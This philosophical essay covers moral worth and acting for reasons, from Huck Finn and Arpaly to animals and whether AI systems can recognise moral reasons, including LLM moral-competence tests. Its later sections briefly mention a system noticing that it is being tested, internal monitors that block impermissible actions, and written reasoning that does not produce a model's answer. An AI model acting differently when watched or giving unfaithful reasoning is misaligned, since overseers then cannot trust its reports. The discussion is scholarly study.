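Some people seem to have the opposite problem from the outsider who measures happiness. The facts that make an act right move them to do it, but they don't think of those facts as reasons and may even be sure the act is wrong.

The usual example is Huck, the narrator of Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*. Running away from an abusive home, he travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows thinks slaves are property, so he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, by helping him escape. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when he meets two slave hunters, he can't do it. He tells them the man on the raft is white, and keeps them away by pretending he is Huck's father and has smallpox. Then he goes back to Jim, feeling that he has done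 wrong.

Someone might make any of these claims on Huck's behalf:

- *He acts for the reason*: Jim's humanity makes it right to protect him, and it also moves Huck to do so.
- *He earns credit*: his act has moral worth.
- *He understands the reason*: he grasps why he should protect Jim, or how Jim's humanity bears on what to do.

In ordinary cases the claims go together. If Sara helps the fallen stranger, most people would make all of them about her. But an argument for one claim may not support the others, and philosophers who write about Huck mostly argue about whether he deserves credit.

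### The shopkeeper and the boy on the raft

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly asks why Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because honesty is good for business, deserves no moral credit. Even if the world were arranged so that honesty always paid and he never cheated anyone, he still wouldn't earn credit. The unreliability of self-interest therefore can't fully explain why he deserves none. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal, and so chooses a fine novel for a reason unrelated to what makes it fine.

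Arpaly proposes that people deserve credit for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and that they deserve more credit the more deeply they care. They needn't believe that these are moral reasons. Julia Markovits defends a similar view. The shopkeeper gets no credit on this view because he is moved only by profit, and what makes fair prices right presumably has to do with his customers.

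Whether Huck deserves praise depends on why he couldn't turn Jim in. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the example into philosophy in 1974, saw a conflict between Huck's morality and his sympathy, which Bennett took to be a mere feeling. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if his reluctance were like people's weakness for animals with big eyes, since he wouldn't be acting for a reason. But she calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". On her reading, Huck keeps noticing as he lives with Jim that Jim talks like him, knows what he knows and shares his superstitions. He never reflects on this, but he increasingly treats Jim as a friend, and once is surprised to find himself apologising to him. By the time he meets the slave hunters, he perceives Jim as a person, and this is largely why he can't betray him.

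She contrasts Huck with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, whose diaries record attacks of pity for the regime's victims. Goebbels blamed his pity on tiredness and got over it easily. Suppose that one evening he was too tired to resist it and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he did this for the same reason as Huck, he would earn hardly any credit, because his compassion moved him to act only when he was exhausted. Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to move him without exhaustion.

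### Concern for doing right

Accounts closer to Kant's own require more. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), Sliwa argues that an act has moral worth if and only if the person does it out of concern for doing what is right and knowledge that this act is right. The shopkeeper may well know that fair prices are right, but he doesn't set them out of concern for doing right. Huck does have that concern, but he acts on it when he sets off in the canoe to turn Jim in. His protecting Jim has no moral worth on this account, because he doesn't know that he ought to do it.

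Arpaly uses an example to show that concern for doing right isn't enough to earn moral credit. Ron, an extremist, believes that killing people is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing, but Tamara's being Jewish isn't what makes it wrong to kill her, and few people would give him credit.

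Sliwa's knowledge requirement seems to exclude Ron, whose true belief about Tamara rests on a false principle and so presumably isn't knowledge. But the requirement may be too strict. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, imagines two people who text a moral question to a wise rabbi. One gets the rabbi's answer. The other gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to be right. Only the first person gains knowledge, yet if both act on the answer, they seem to deserve equal credit. Sinhababu concludes that acting on a justified true belief that the act is right deserves as much credit as acting on knowledge. This view still excludes Ron, provided he has no justification for his principle.

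A different complaint is that wanting to do right as such is an unattractive motive. In *One Desire Too Many*, Nathan Robert Howard sets out the common charge that this desire alienates people from things they should care about for their own sake, such as justice and other people's welfare. A stranger with a sprained ankle might well prefer a helper who was thinking about the ankle rather than about doing right. But people can care about both, and explicit moral concern doesn't always look cold. In *Trying to Act Rightly*, Johnson King compares Huck with Finn, the stormtrooper in *Star Wars* who frees a prisoner. When the prisoner asks why, Finn answers, sweating, that it is the right thing to do.

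### Doing right by accident

Johnson King argues that if Huck really is as Arpaly describes him, he does the right thing by accident. Slightly shortened, the argument is:

1. An act lacks moral worth if the person does the right thing by accident.
2. For any property F, a person does something F by accident if she has no idea that her act is F.
3. When Huck helps Jim, he has no idea that this is right.
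4. So Huck does the right thing by accident, and his act lacks moral worth.

Arpaly accepts the first premise, since the trouble with the shopkeeper was that he did right only by accident. The third comes from her own description of Huck, who she says doesn't have the belief that he is acting rightly "anywhere in his head". Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the second premise.

Johnson King supports it with the example of a dancer who improvises a piece. An expert in the audience realises that her movements spell out Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore, which signals letters with the arms. The dancer meant to make those movements, and they make the dance a rendition of the poem. But she knows neither semaphore nor the poem, so she signals it by accident. Huck is arguably worse off than the dancer, because he has asked himself whether helping Jim is right and decided that it isn't,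 while she has never wondered whether her dance spells anything.

One might object that the dance spells the poem only because of a code the dancer has never learned, whereas Jim's humanity makes it right to help him without any such background condition. Johnson King replies that rightness needs background conditions too. If Jim were a serial killer on the run, he would be just as human, but Huck ought not to hide him.

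The reply is correct, but it suggests a way to distinguish Huck from the dancer. She would have made the same movements if the semaphore code had been different, even though they would then have spelled nonsense. Huck may have been more selective about whom he protected. In an earlier chapter he sends help to a gang of murderers stranded on a wrecked steamboat, but he wants them rescued so that they can hang when their time comes. If his readiness to protect people from the law depends on what they have done, it is no coincidence that he protects someone he ought to protect. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, defends accounts like Arpaly's by appealing to conditional reasons. On a natural reading, Jim's humanity would be a reason to hide him only if he isn't dangerous, and someone can respond to that condition as well as to the reason.

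In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton attacks the second premise. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which tips the bicycle into the turn. Children learn to do this without realising it, and most adult cyclists don't know they do it. But they do it reliably whenever they need to, so it isn't an accident. Johnson King could answer that the cyclist at least knows she is turning left, and turns the handlebars to the right as part of that. But Huck also knows that he is protecting his friend, even though he doesn't know that doing so is right.

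Johnson King also suggests that so many philosophers have sided with Huck because they admire him without specifying what for. He could deserve praise for having a good trait without deserving praise for *acting rightly*. This distinction is fair, and it narrows the dispute, since Arpaly accepts that Huck would be a better person if his convictions weren't appalling. But Ron's case is a problem for this view, because Johnson King doesn't require knowledge for moral worth, and Ron tries to act rightly and succeeds. If he earns credit for acting rightly while Huck doesn't, this kind of credit is a poor guide to whom we should admire. If his false principle means that he too does right by accident, then believing truly that an act is right, and doing it for that reason, doesn't rule out accidents. Ron's case therefore seems to reduce the advantage that, according to Isserow in *Moral Worth and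 Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, Kantian accounts are supposed to have, which is that praiseworthiness is never accidental on them.

### Whether anyone is quite so unaware

Some patients with brain damage can avoid obstacles they apparently aren't aware of seeing, a condition known as blindsight. Holton says that Arpaly's Huck has *moral blindsight*, because he acts for a moral reason without being aware that he is doing so. Holton doesn't think this is impossible, but he doubts that Twain's Huck is an example.

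When Twain read the scene aloud on a tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck couldn't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". In a passage written for the tour the following year, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up, and that it is getting ready to do the same because he didn't. Holton infers that Huck's loyalty to Jim must already seem moral to Huck, since otherwise giving Jim up couldn't have troubled his conscience. Johnson King also finds it natural to read Huck as having some half-formed sense that he is doing right.

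Holton gives two reasons to expect moral blindsight to be rare. First, people like to think well of themselves, so if good reasons move them, they have a motive to notice. Second, sympathy tends to produce moral belief, much as seeing something tends to produce the belief that it is there. Someone who feels for a friend in danger will usually come to think that she ought to help him. She can reject that thought, but the impression that she ought to help remains, just as two lines in a drawing can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal.

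Arpaly has said that it doesn't matter whether she reads Twain correctly, since she needs only a possible case. Holton answers that readers form their good opinion of Huck over many pages about him and Jim, so we can't change Huck and assume they would still think well of him. This is a sensible warning about relying on our reactions to fiction, but it does less damage to Arpaly's account. She claims only that Huck's credit doesn't come from believing he is doing right, which doesn't require him to be certain he is doing wrong.

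The account does not depend on Huck alone. Arpaly mentions a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* about, preaches selfishness, and then loses sleep helping his classmates. He may suspect deep down that helping is good, but it would be strange to withhold credit until we had found out. The cases of complete unawareness that are hardest to dispute may be small ones, since Holton allows that people often do minor kindnesses without noticing. For example, a teacher might always wait a little longer for a shy pupil to answer, and be surprised when a colleague points it out.

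### Animals

In 2003 an elephant in Kenya named Grace found the matriarch of another family collapsed. Grace used her tusks to lift the matriarch to her feet, and stayed nearby when the matriarch fell again. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that some animals are moral *subjects*. Emotions such as concern for another animal can move them to act, and these emotions are sensitive to what is good or bad in a situation, even though the animals can't reflect on them or ask whether they are justified. But Rowlands denies that these animals are moral *agents*, which he defines as beings responsible for what they do. So on his view Grace may act for a moral reason, but he doesn't claim that she earns credit for it.

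Christine Korsgaard, whose best-known statement of her view is *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), thinks that acting on a reason takes more than this, because the agent must be aware of the reason *as* a ground for acting. In her later work she allows that instinct makes an animal perceive things as calling for a response, so that it sees a predator as something to flee from and flees with a purpose. A person who feels like fleeing can also notice the impulse and ask whether the danger is a reason to act on it. She thinks only a being who can ask this question is aware of a reason as a ground for acting.

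Rowlands answers that stepping back from an impulse only produces another state of mind, one about the impulse. If the impulse could carry an animal along, the second state could carry a person along too. Hofmann has similar doubts about McDowell, who also requires people to be able to recognise their reasons as reasons.

Huck poses a different problem for Korsgaard. He does step back from his wish to protect Jim and ask whether he should act on it, but he decides that he shouldn't and then acts on it anyway. If people act for a reason only when they endorse it, he didn't act for a reason when he lied to the slave hunters. But then it makes no difference whether Jim's humanity or a mere weakness for big eyes moved him to lie, and surely it does. Korsgaard could reply that Huck did something good without fully governing himself. That sounds right, but it describes a flaw in how Huck runs his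 life, and Jim's humanity could still have been his reason.

Hans-Johann Glock, in *Can Animals Act for Reasons?* (2009), argues that they can. He takes reasons to be facts about the world, not states of mind, so an animal can act in the light of a reason without thinking about its own beliefs or desires. This doesn't tell us which responses to facts are more than reflexes, since a knee jerk is also a response to a fact. The idea of *treating* a fact as a reason is more useful here. If Grace would try something else when lifting failed, and leave the matriarch alone once the matriarch could walk, then she is plausibly responding to the matriarch's trouble. She isn't responding to it if she would keep trying to lift any large grey object on the ground.

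Such variation is good evidence of what moves an animal, but it may not be what acting for a reason consists in. *A theory of assessability for reasonableness* (Forcehimes, 2025) describes a car that scans your brain and would make you put on your seat belt if you weren't about to. You think about crashes and put the belt on without the car intervening. You would have worn it whatever you thought, but the car did nothing, so it seems irrelevant to whether you acted reasonably. Similarly, Huck would still have lied for his own reason even if a hypnotist had been standing by to make him lie if he wavered.

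Forcehimes argues that acts and attitudes can be assessed as reasonable or unreasonable only if critical reasoning produces them by performing its function. He calls hand-washing caused by a brain tumour *areasonable*, meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable. He says the same of what cognitively unsophisticated animals do, even when it is intelligent. He also thinks that this boundary is sharp. A child may gain control over her actions by degrees, but none of them can be "a bit" assessable for reasonableness.

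This doesn't count against Rowlands or Glock. Forcehimes assumes that unsophisticated animals are areasonable and tests theories against that assumption, so he gives no separate argument for it. It would also be odd to use his boundary to decide who acts for reasons. Huck reasoned that he should turn Jim in. If his lie to the slave hunters wasn't the product of reasoning, it is areasonable, like the handwashing. Yet Jim's humanity can explain why Huck protected him as a person worth protecting, while a tumour can't explain handwashing in that way. It is better to say that an act can be done for a reason even if it can't be assessed for reasonableness.

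Animals are a harder case for Arpaly. If Grace responds to another elephant's distress because of what makes it good to help, she seems to meet much the same condition as Huck, yet few people want to give elephants moral credit. Arpaly can say that elephants have no duties, so nothing Grace does is morally right in the sense that matters for praise. But then credit depends on what sort of creature the agent is as well as on what moves her.

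### Credit without understanding

None of these arguments shows that Huck or Grace understands anything about reasons. Arpaly herself says that Huck lacks moral insight. He couldn't explain why he should protect Jim, so he fails several of Hills's tests. He also fails Dishaw's, which require him to be disposed to use Jim's humanity correctly when he deliberates. When Huck deliberates, he looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, and it never occurs to him that Jim's being a person might settle the matter. Riaz's silent experts can't explain their moral judgements either, but unlike Huck, they judge correctly.

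A defender of Huck might say that he has practical know-how instead. Sinhababu reports that J. J. Cunningham's account of moral worth requires the person to know how to respond to the reasons that make the act right. Huck seems to know how to respond to Jim, but he learned this by living with Jim on a raft, and he might do nothing for an enslaved man he had never met. If so, his know-how covers too few cases to amount to much understanding.

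Holton's Huck, who half recognises the claim that Jim has on him, does somewhat better. Twain remembered a similar half-recognition of his own, when he had begun to see something but had not yet understood it. When he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him. He believed the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed somehow wrong, "though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain".

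Sliwa's account of moral worth separates credit from understanding in another way. Tom knows from his adviser that he ought to help the stranger. If he helps out of concern for doing right, his act has moral worth on this account, even if he could say little about why pain matters or whether a dog's pain would count too. Arpaly and Sliwa disagree about Huck, but both allow people to earn credit for acts whose reasons they don't understand. Hills doesn't, and if either Arpaly or Sliwa is right, her case for valuing understanding has to rest on its other benefits.

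Arpaly names some of these. People who can't tell their virtues from their vices are likely to try to make themselves worse, as Huck does when he resolves to turn Jim in. Some good acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are also very hard to do without thinking well about morality. A man with Huck's sympathies and opinions might hide a runaway friend in his barn and then vote for a law that would send the friend back.

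## Arguments over whether a machine can recognise a reason as a reason

A care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine, and he refuses. The robot can accept his refusal or alert his family. Graff (2024) uses this example to show how much the right choice depends on details, such as whether the man can still decide for himself and how overbearing his family is. Suppose the robot alerts them, and this is right because he could die without the medicine. The danger might be the robot's reason for alerting them, much as Jim's humanity was Huck's reason for lying, or it might only trigger the alert, as smoke triggers an alarm. Philosophers disagree about whether a fact could ever be more than a trigger for a machine.

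### Two objections to autonomous weapons

Some of the arguments against machines come from a debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to such weapons. One is about whether anyone could codify moral judgement, that is, write it down as rules:

1. No list of rules can capture moral judgement.
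2. A machine can do only what its programmers can write down as rules.
3. So no machine can replicate moral judgement.

The other objection applies even if a machine could somehow make the same choices as a good person:

1. A decision to kill is morally deficient, even if it is correct, unless someone makes it for the right reasons.
2. Machines don't act for reasons.
3. So a machine's decision to kill is always morally deficient.

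The claim about right reasons is plausible. A soldier who spares civilians only to protect his pension is like Kant's shopkeeper, and most people would want soldiers to have better reasons than that. But the claim that machines don't act for reasons needs a separate argument.

Semler challenges it with the standard theory of action, which says that people act intentionally when suitable mental states, such as beliefs and desires, cause their actions in the right way. If a machine believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right, and helped because of that belief and desire, it would be acting for a moral reason.

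In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (January 2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems have no beliefs or desires, both on theories that attribute mental states to make sense of behaviour and on theories that require internal representations. Semler therefore accepts that the machines of that time didn't act for reasons, but not that machines never could.

### Feeling the pull of a reason

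In 2021 Carissa Véliz called algorithms "moral zombies", because like philosophical zombies they feel nothing. As Semler reports it, her argument is roughly this:

1. To respond to a moral reason, one must "feel the pull" of it.
2. Only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can feel the pull of anything.
3. Algorithms aren't sentient.
4. So algorithms don't respond to moral reasons.

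Semler rejects the first premise. People often feel the pull of a reason, but they can also follow their reasoning when they feel nothing, or when their feelings pull equally in both directions. If we found out that feelings had played no part in a long series of someone's moral decisions, each adapted to the circumstances, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also get in the way. Ronald Arkin has claimed that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they aren't subject to fear or frustration.

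Arkin's claim shows at most that feelings are sometimes a bad guide. The woman who decides without feeling is a better example, but she is still a conscious person. Véliz could say that the woman learned what matters from earlier feelings, as an experienced nurse may have done.

Véliz also thinks that feeling explains why people care, because we imagine the pleasure or pain an action might cause and this motivates us. Semler notes that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure. That doesn't quite answer Véliz, because the pleasure or pain we imagine may be someone else's. A man who invites his difficult brother to a wedding may be thinking of how hurt his brother would be if he were left out, and not of his own comfort.

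Semler's better reply is that a desire needn't involve any feeling. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and wanting it may not feel like anything to her. A machine could similarly want other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

Whether this is enough depends on what it is to take a fact as a reason. On the appearance account, Sara takes the stranger's pain as a reason because it strikes her as calling for help. If this has to be a conscious experience, a machine without consciousness can't have it, and Véliz is right. Semler's description of recognising a reason doesn't mention experience and is closer to the treating account, which a machine could in principle satisfy without feeling anything.

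### Learning without a rulebook

The argument from codifiability now looks dated, because nobody has to write a moral rulebook for a language model. Engineers train a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then train it further on examples of better and worse answers. The trained model may give sensible advice about the old man's medicine, though no programmer wrote a rule about medicine.

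A defender of the argument could reply that the finished network is still a program, because its numbers and the instructions for combining them form a very long but finite rule for turning one piece of text into another. This is true, but it makes the premise about moral judgement harder to believe. When McDowell denied that rules could capture what a kind person knows, he meant rules that someone could apply mechanically. Billions of numbers that nobody can read aren't an obvious counterexample to his claim. If the premise means that no finite mechanism can do what a good moral judge does, it seems to rule out human brains too.

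Graff gives a more careful version of the objection, arguing that rules written in advance would fail the care robot. One might tell it to call the family if they are "appropriately concerned", but it would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other ways. Graff accepts that neural networks may avoid this problem because they learn which features to use. In 2006 Marcello Guarini trained a network on sixty students' opinions about moral cases, and it handled new cases with some accuracy.

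Graff objects that we can't trust how such networks will generalise. Any finite set of examples is compatible with many ways of going on. Wittgenstein's pupil, told to keep adding two, wrote 1004 after 1000. People mostly go on in the same way because they share a biology, an upbringing and a sense of what is similar to what. Neural networks lack this shared background, which Wittgenstein called a "form of life". In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people saw no real difference, but the network classified it as a gibbon. The care robot might likewise handle a hundred refusals well and then ignore one because the old man made it in rhyme.

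Graff argues that the problem would be hard to fix with more examples. Moral situations are harder to put into training data than pictures are, since what matters may include years of shared memories. A network's mistakes are also harder to correct than a person's. If a woman has been unkind, we can ask how she would feel in the other person's place, and her reaction gives us some idea of whether she has understood. Graff says that we can't do this with a network and can only retrain it.

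This fits networks that learn from labels such as "wrong" better than it fits language models. The text that language models learn from is full of reproaches, excuses and explanations of why something was cruel. A language model asked to imagine the old man's point of view will also usually say something relevant.

Graff could answer that a machine's reply is weaker evidence than a person's. When a friend says "I hadn't thought of that" in a chastened voice, we know roughly what lies behind the words. A language model trained on people's apologies might produce the same words with something very different behind them. I think this is a serious worry about how we could know that a machine recognises reasons, but it doesn't show that no machine does, and Graff accepts that a network could in principle learn to do the right thing often enough.

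Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a doctoral candidate in philosophy, takes a middle position in the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025). In Kant's ethics, people should test their maxims, the principles they act on, such as "I will keep my promises". Critics say this ignores context, such as whether someone made a promise under duress. Some Kantians reply that people apply maxims with practical judgement, a skill in seeing which facts matter. Sanwoolu thinks the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can do something equivalent because it is sensitive to context, but she doesn't think this makes it a moral agent. She thinks machines could behave well by imitation, as children do when they copy honest adults before they are fully formed moral agents.

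The transformer's sensitivity to context isn't specifically moral, however. It uses the surrounding words to distinguish a river bank from a savings bank as readily as to detect that someone made a promise under duress. Training has to determine which parts of the context affect a moral answer, so only a trained model could have anything equivalent to practical judgement. The comparison with children also leaves out that we are content for them to imitate honesty partly because we expect them to see the point of it later.

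### Whether machines have reasons of their own

A more radical objection is that there are no moral reasons for a machine to recognise as its own. Graff, in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a doctoral thesis from March 2026, argues that none of the main accounts of reasons can say convincingly whether AI systems have moral reasons. Graff proposes a Wittgensteinian account instead:

1. A being has moral reasons only if it shares our form of life.
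2. AI systems that exist now, or may exist in the foreseeable future, don't share it.
3. So these systems have no moral reasons.

Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* describes the idea that making moral choices depends on belonging to a moral community, whose members teach one another and hold one another to account.

Even if this is right, a machine might still be able to recognise a reason. A reason is always a reason *for* someone, so the old man's refusal might give the robot no reason to act but still give his daughter a reason to visit. A machine that advised her would only need to recognise her reason.

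The first premise is also doubtful. Semler's thesis on artificial moral agency begins with TJ, an extraterrestrial whose body is nothing like ours but who speaks English and can deal with people. If TJ could easily help a stranger TJ knew to be in agony, it would be odd to say that growing up on another planet left TJ with no reason to help. Graff could answer that TJ would come to share our form of life by living among us. But language models also take part in many human conversations, and it isn't clear how much sharing is enough.

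Graff also denies that AI systems have motivating reasons. A bank may explain that its program turned down a loan because the applicant's income was too low. In both the thesis and *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff denies that such an explanation gives the program's reason, even though it sounds as if it does.

Eva Schmidt, Kevin Baum and Timo Speith disagree. In an abstract for Utrecht University's 2026 workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, they say that explaining a system's output by its practical reasons can truly describe what drives the output, and need not be just a convenient fiction. However, an accurate account of what drives an output is only part of what they need. They may be right that the low income drove the refusal, but a cold room also drives a thermostat to turn on the heating, and few people would say that the thermostat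 has a reason.

### Acting from a principle

The political philosopher John Rawls held that people count as full members of society if they have a sense of justice and a conception of what is good for them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could have both without being sentient. This is difficult to show because a sense of justice involves acting *from* principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them. A critic could say that this distinction makes no sense for a machine that has only behaviour.

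Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer by asking why Rawls needs the distinction. He wanted to exclude people who keep fair rules only while the rules suit them and would break them if they gained an advantage over others. On this reading, their fault is that their compliance is fragile, however it feels to them. A system would act from the principles if it kept to them across a wide range of circumstances, including those in which breaking them would benefit it. Researchers could put it in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it applied the same principles. A sophisticated system might notice that it was being tested, but nobody can rerun a person's life in this way at all. Kant thought that people can't be certain even of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand certainty about a machine's.

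This reply works against the fair-weather citizen, but a system can be reliable without acting from the principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that a monitor inside the system might make it reliable by blocking any proposed action that broke the principles. A crooked accountant might similarly have an honest partner who catches every fraud before it leaves the office. The firm's books would be reliably free of fraud, but the accountant wouldn't be acting from honesty. If we count the whole firm as the system, and not just the accountant, its reliability still comes entirely from the partner's honesty, so we would have to ask whether the monitor acts from the principles or only in accordance with them.

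Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that current systems have a sense of justice, and expect that engineers would have to build one deliberately. But they say that leading language models already show "considerable normative competence". These models can explain the major moral theories well enough to pass a graduate exam, identify what matters in new cases, and reason coherently about how general principles apply to them. These abilities are impressive, but Dishaw's hedge fund manager, who still raises the price, could have many of them too.

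Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also suggest a way to look inside a system. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have shown that this written reasoning doesn't always produce the answer, and they can sometimes tell from the network's internal activity whether it did. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that if we can tell when a system isn't acting from a given reason, this suggests we can also tell when it is.

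That doesn't follow in general. A doctor who sees a patient sprinting can tell that his leg isn't broken, but she can't tell that it is broken just because he won't run. In this case, though, the method may provide evidence either way. Researchers can alter how a network represents a premise and see whether its conclusion changes, which nobody can do with Huck. If altering how the care robot represents the danger to the old man stopped it from calling his family, that representation presumably helped cause the call.

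The experiment would show that the danger caused the robot to call, but not that the robot took it to count *in favour of* calling. The robot might be like Boghossian's depressive, whose cheerful thoughts cause gloomy ones without his taking them as support for the gloomy ones. Further experiments could test whether the danger also made the robot try a neighbour when nobody answered, weigh the call against the man's privacy, and stop once he had taken his medicine. If it did, the robot would be treating the danger as a reason in many of the ways a person does.

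### A component labelled "reason"

Another approach is to write the reasons into the machine. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a system with three parts. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can be a language model, chooses the most useful action of those types. A guard blocks the chosen action if it isn't permissible.

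The moral module contains kinds of fact that can be reasons, rules that link each kind to a type of action, and a ranking for when the rules conflict. In one example, an AI therapist has two rules. The fact that information is private is a reason to protect it, and the fact that a patient wants something done is a reason to do it. The second rule ranks higher.

A patient then writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The moral module requires the system to keep the patient's location private, so the system does nothing. An adviser, who could be a human overseer or a committee of experts, objects that the system should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds a third rule, to report such risks, and ranks it above privacy.

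This system has an explicit entry for each reason, but if a programmer changed the word "reason" to "trigger" throughout, the therapist would behave exactly as before. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss an older toy problem, "Cake or Death", that shows how little a moral label can mean. In it, a program doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake three people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if cake is ethical, and killing earns 3 if death is. The best strategy is to ask a companion which is ethical and then do it. They point out that, if we take the points to measure what is ethical, killing the three people would sometimes be the morally best thing to do. The program resembles the version of Tom who would have helped people in red hats if his adviser had told him to.

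GRACE is more sensible, since its adviser cites facts such as the risk of harm, but it too would accept a rule about red hats. It also has no account of why harm is a reason. Knoks and Slavkovik say that explaining this takes a moral theory, such as one about bad consequences or respect for dignity. Dishaw wouldn't count this against GRACE, because someone can understand how a promise bears on what to do without knowing why promises bind. He would ask whether the system uses the reason correctly. Suppose another patient mentions that she has stopped eating. The new rule will help her only if something in the system recognises this as a risk of harm, which the rule itself can't do.

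A language model has no component labelled "reason". Jahn and colleagues regard this as a defect, because a single process then works out both what is permissible and what is useful, and nobody can inspect or contest the grounds for the model's decisions. This is a good practical argument for labels as an aid to human oversight, and Jahn and colleagues don't claim that their own system is a moral agent. But the lack of a label doesn't show that a language model can't take facts as reasons, since nobody has found a labelled component in Sara's brain either.

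The judgement account requires the concept of a reason, and having a concept plausibly takes more than having a label, so GRACE may not satisfy the account merely by having a label for reasons. Semler mentions the idea that anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. GRACE's moral module can apply the rule that a patient's wish is a reason, but its rules give it no way to question whether a wish really is one. A language model can express that doubt at length, but it is less clear whether what it says about reasons affects what it does.

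The two designs could also be combined. GRACE ranks its rules, but a ranking doesn't determine when several weak reasons together outweigh a strong one. Graff has developed a formal system that gives rules numerical values so that reasons can add up, and has sketched how a program could learn the values by a method used to train neural networks. But Knoks and Slavkovik object to treating a learning program's rewards as reasons, partly because reasons come in different kinds and should be more than numbers that can always be added.

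GRACE's rules also fail to settle one of its designers' examples. Suppose the patient who is going to the park adds, "please do not intervene in my plan!" The patient's wish is now a reason to do nothing and the risk of harm is a reason to report it, but the ranking doesn't place either reason above the other. The moral module therefore permits both options. The decision-making module must then choose, and may consider how serious the risk is, whether help would arrive in time, and how each option would affect the system's other goals. If that module is a language model, the part of the system that has no label for reasons makes the hardest moral decision.

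## What tests of language models show about moral considerations

A language model may advise a man to visit his widowed father because the father is lonely, or it may give the same advice because nearly every advice column it learned from recommends visiting. Julia Haas and ten colleagues propose ways to tell such cases apart in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, explained to UAB Reporter (2026) that its main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper performs well but is not competent in this sense.

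Most tests measure performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements. A model could match them from memory, or by imitating the surface of moral reasoning with no stable commitments underneath. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that the roadmap calls this second possibility the "facsimile problem". The roadmap therefore recommends asking models questions they have never seen, in several wordings and with varied details, to see whether their answers change only when they should. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie keeps a surprise party secret. Whether the lie falls on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference.

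Models have often failed this kind of check. Some gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they picked from a list or wrote a short reply. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which examined older models such as Llama 2, found that very small changes to the labels in a prompt could alter a model's apparent moral preferences.

The word "competence" is contested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Narrower questions are easier to test, such as whether a model picks out a feature as morally relevant, whether it links the feature to a reason, whether it applies that reason when the case changes, and whether the reason affects what the model does.

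### Picking out what matters

Test questions usually leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather or the day of the week, that someone who comes across an injured person in the street ignores. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) suspected that this makes models look better than they are, and ran two experiments to test this.

The study began with twelve published dilemmas, such as whether Margaret should drive an hour to surprise her mother in a nursing home. GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 each had to list the morally relevant features, say how important they were and why they mattered, reach a judgement, and name any further information that would help. Lay people answered the same questions, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek and Claude did better than the lay people at picking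 out features. Only GPT-4o did better at linking the features to reasons, and no model did worse than the lay people at any task.

The other experiment used twelve unpublished stories with few morally loaded words and plenty of irrelevant detail. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek now did worse than lay people at picking out features. Claude's deficit was the largest, and it implies that judges would prefer the lay person's answer about 59% of the time. None of the models differed from lay people in linking features to reasons. Neither did a group of professional philosophers, who were no better than lay people at any of the tasks.

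The models may have done worse because of the irrelevant detail, or because they had never seen the stories before, since the experimenters changed both at once. Kilov and colleagues also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each case. So the result doesn't show that these models, all now old, were worse than an ordinary person at noticing what matters.

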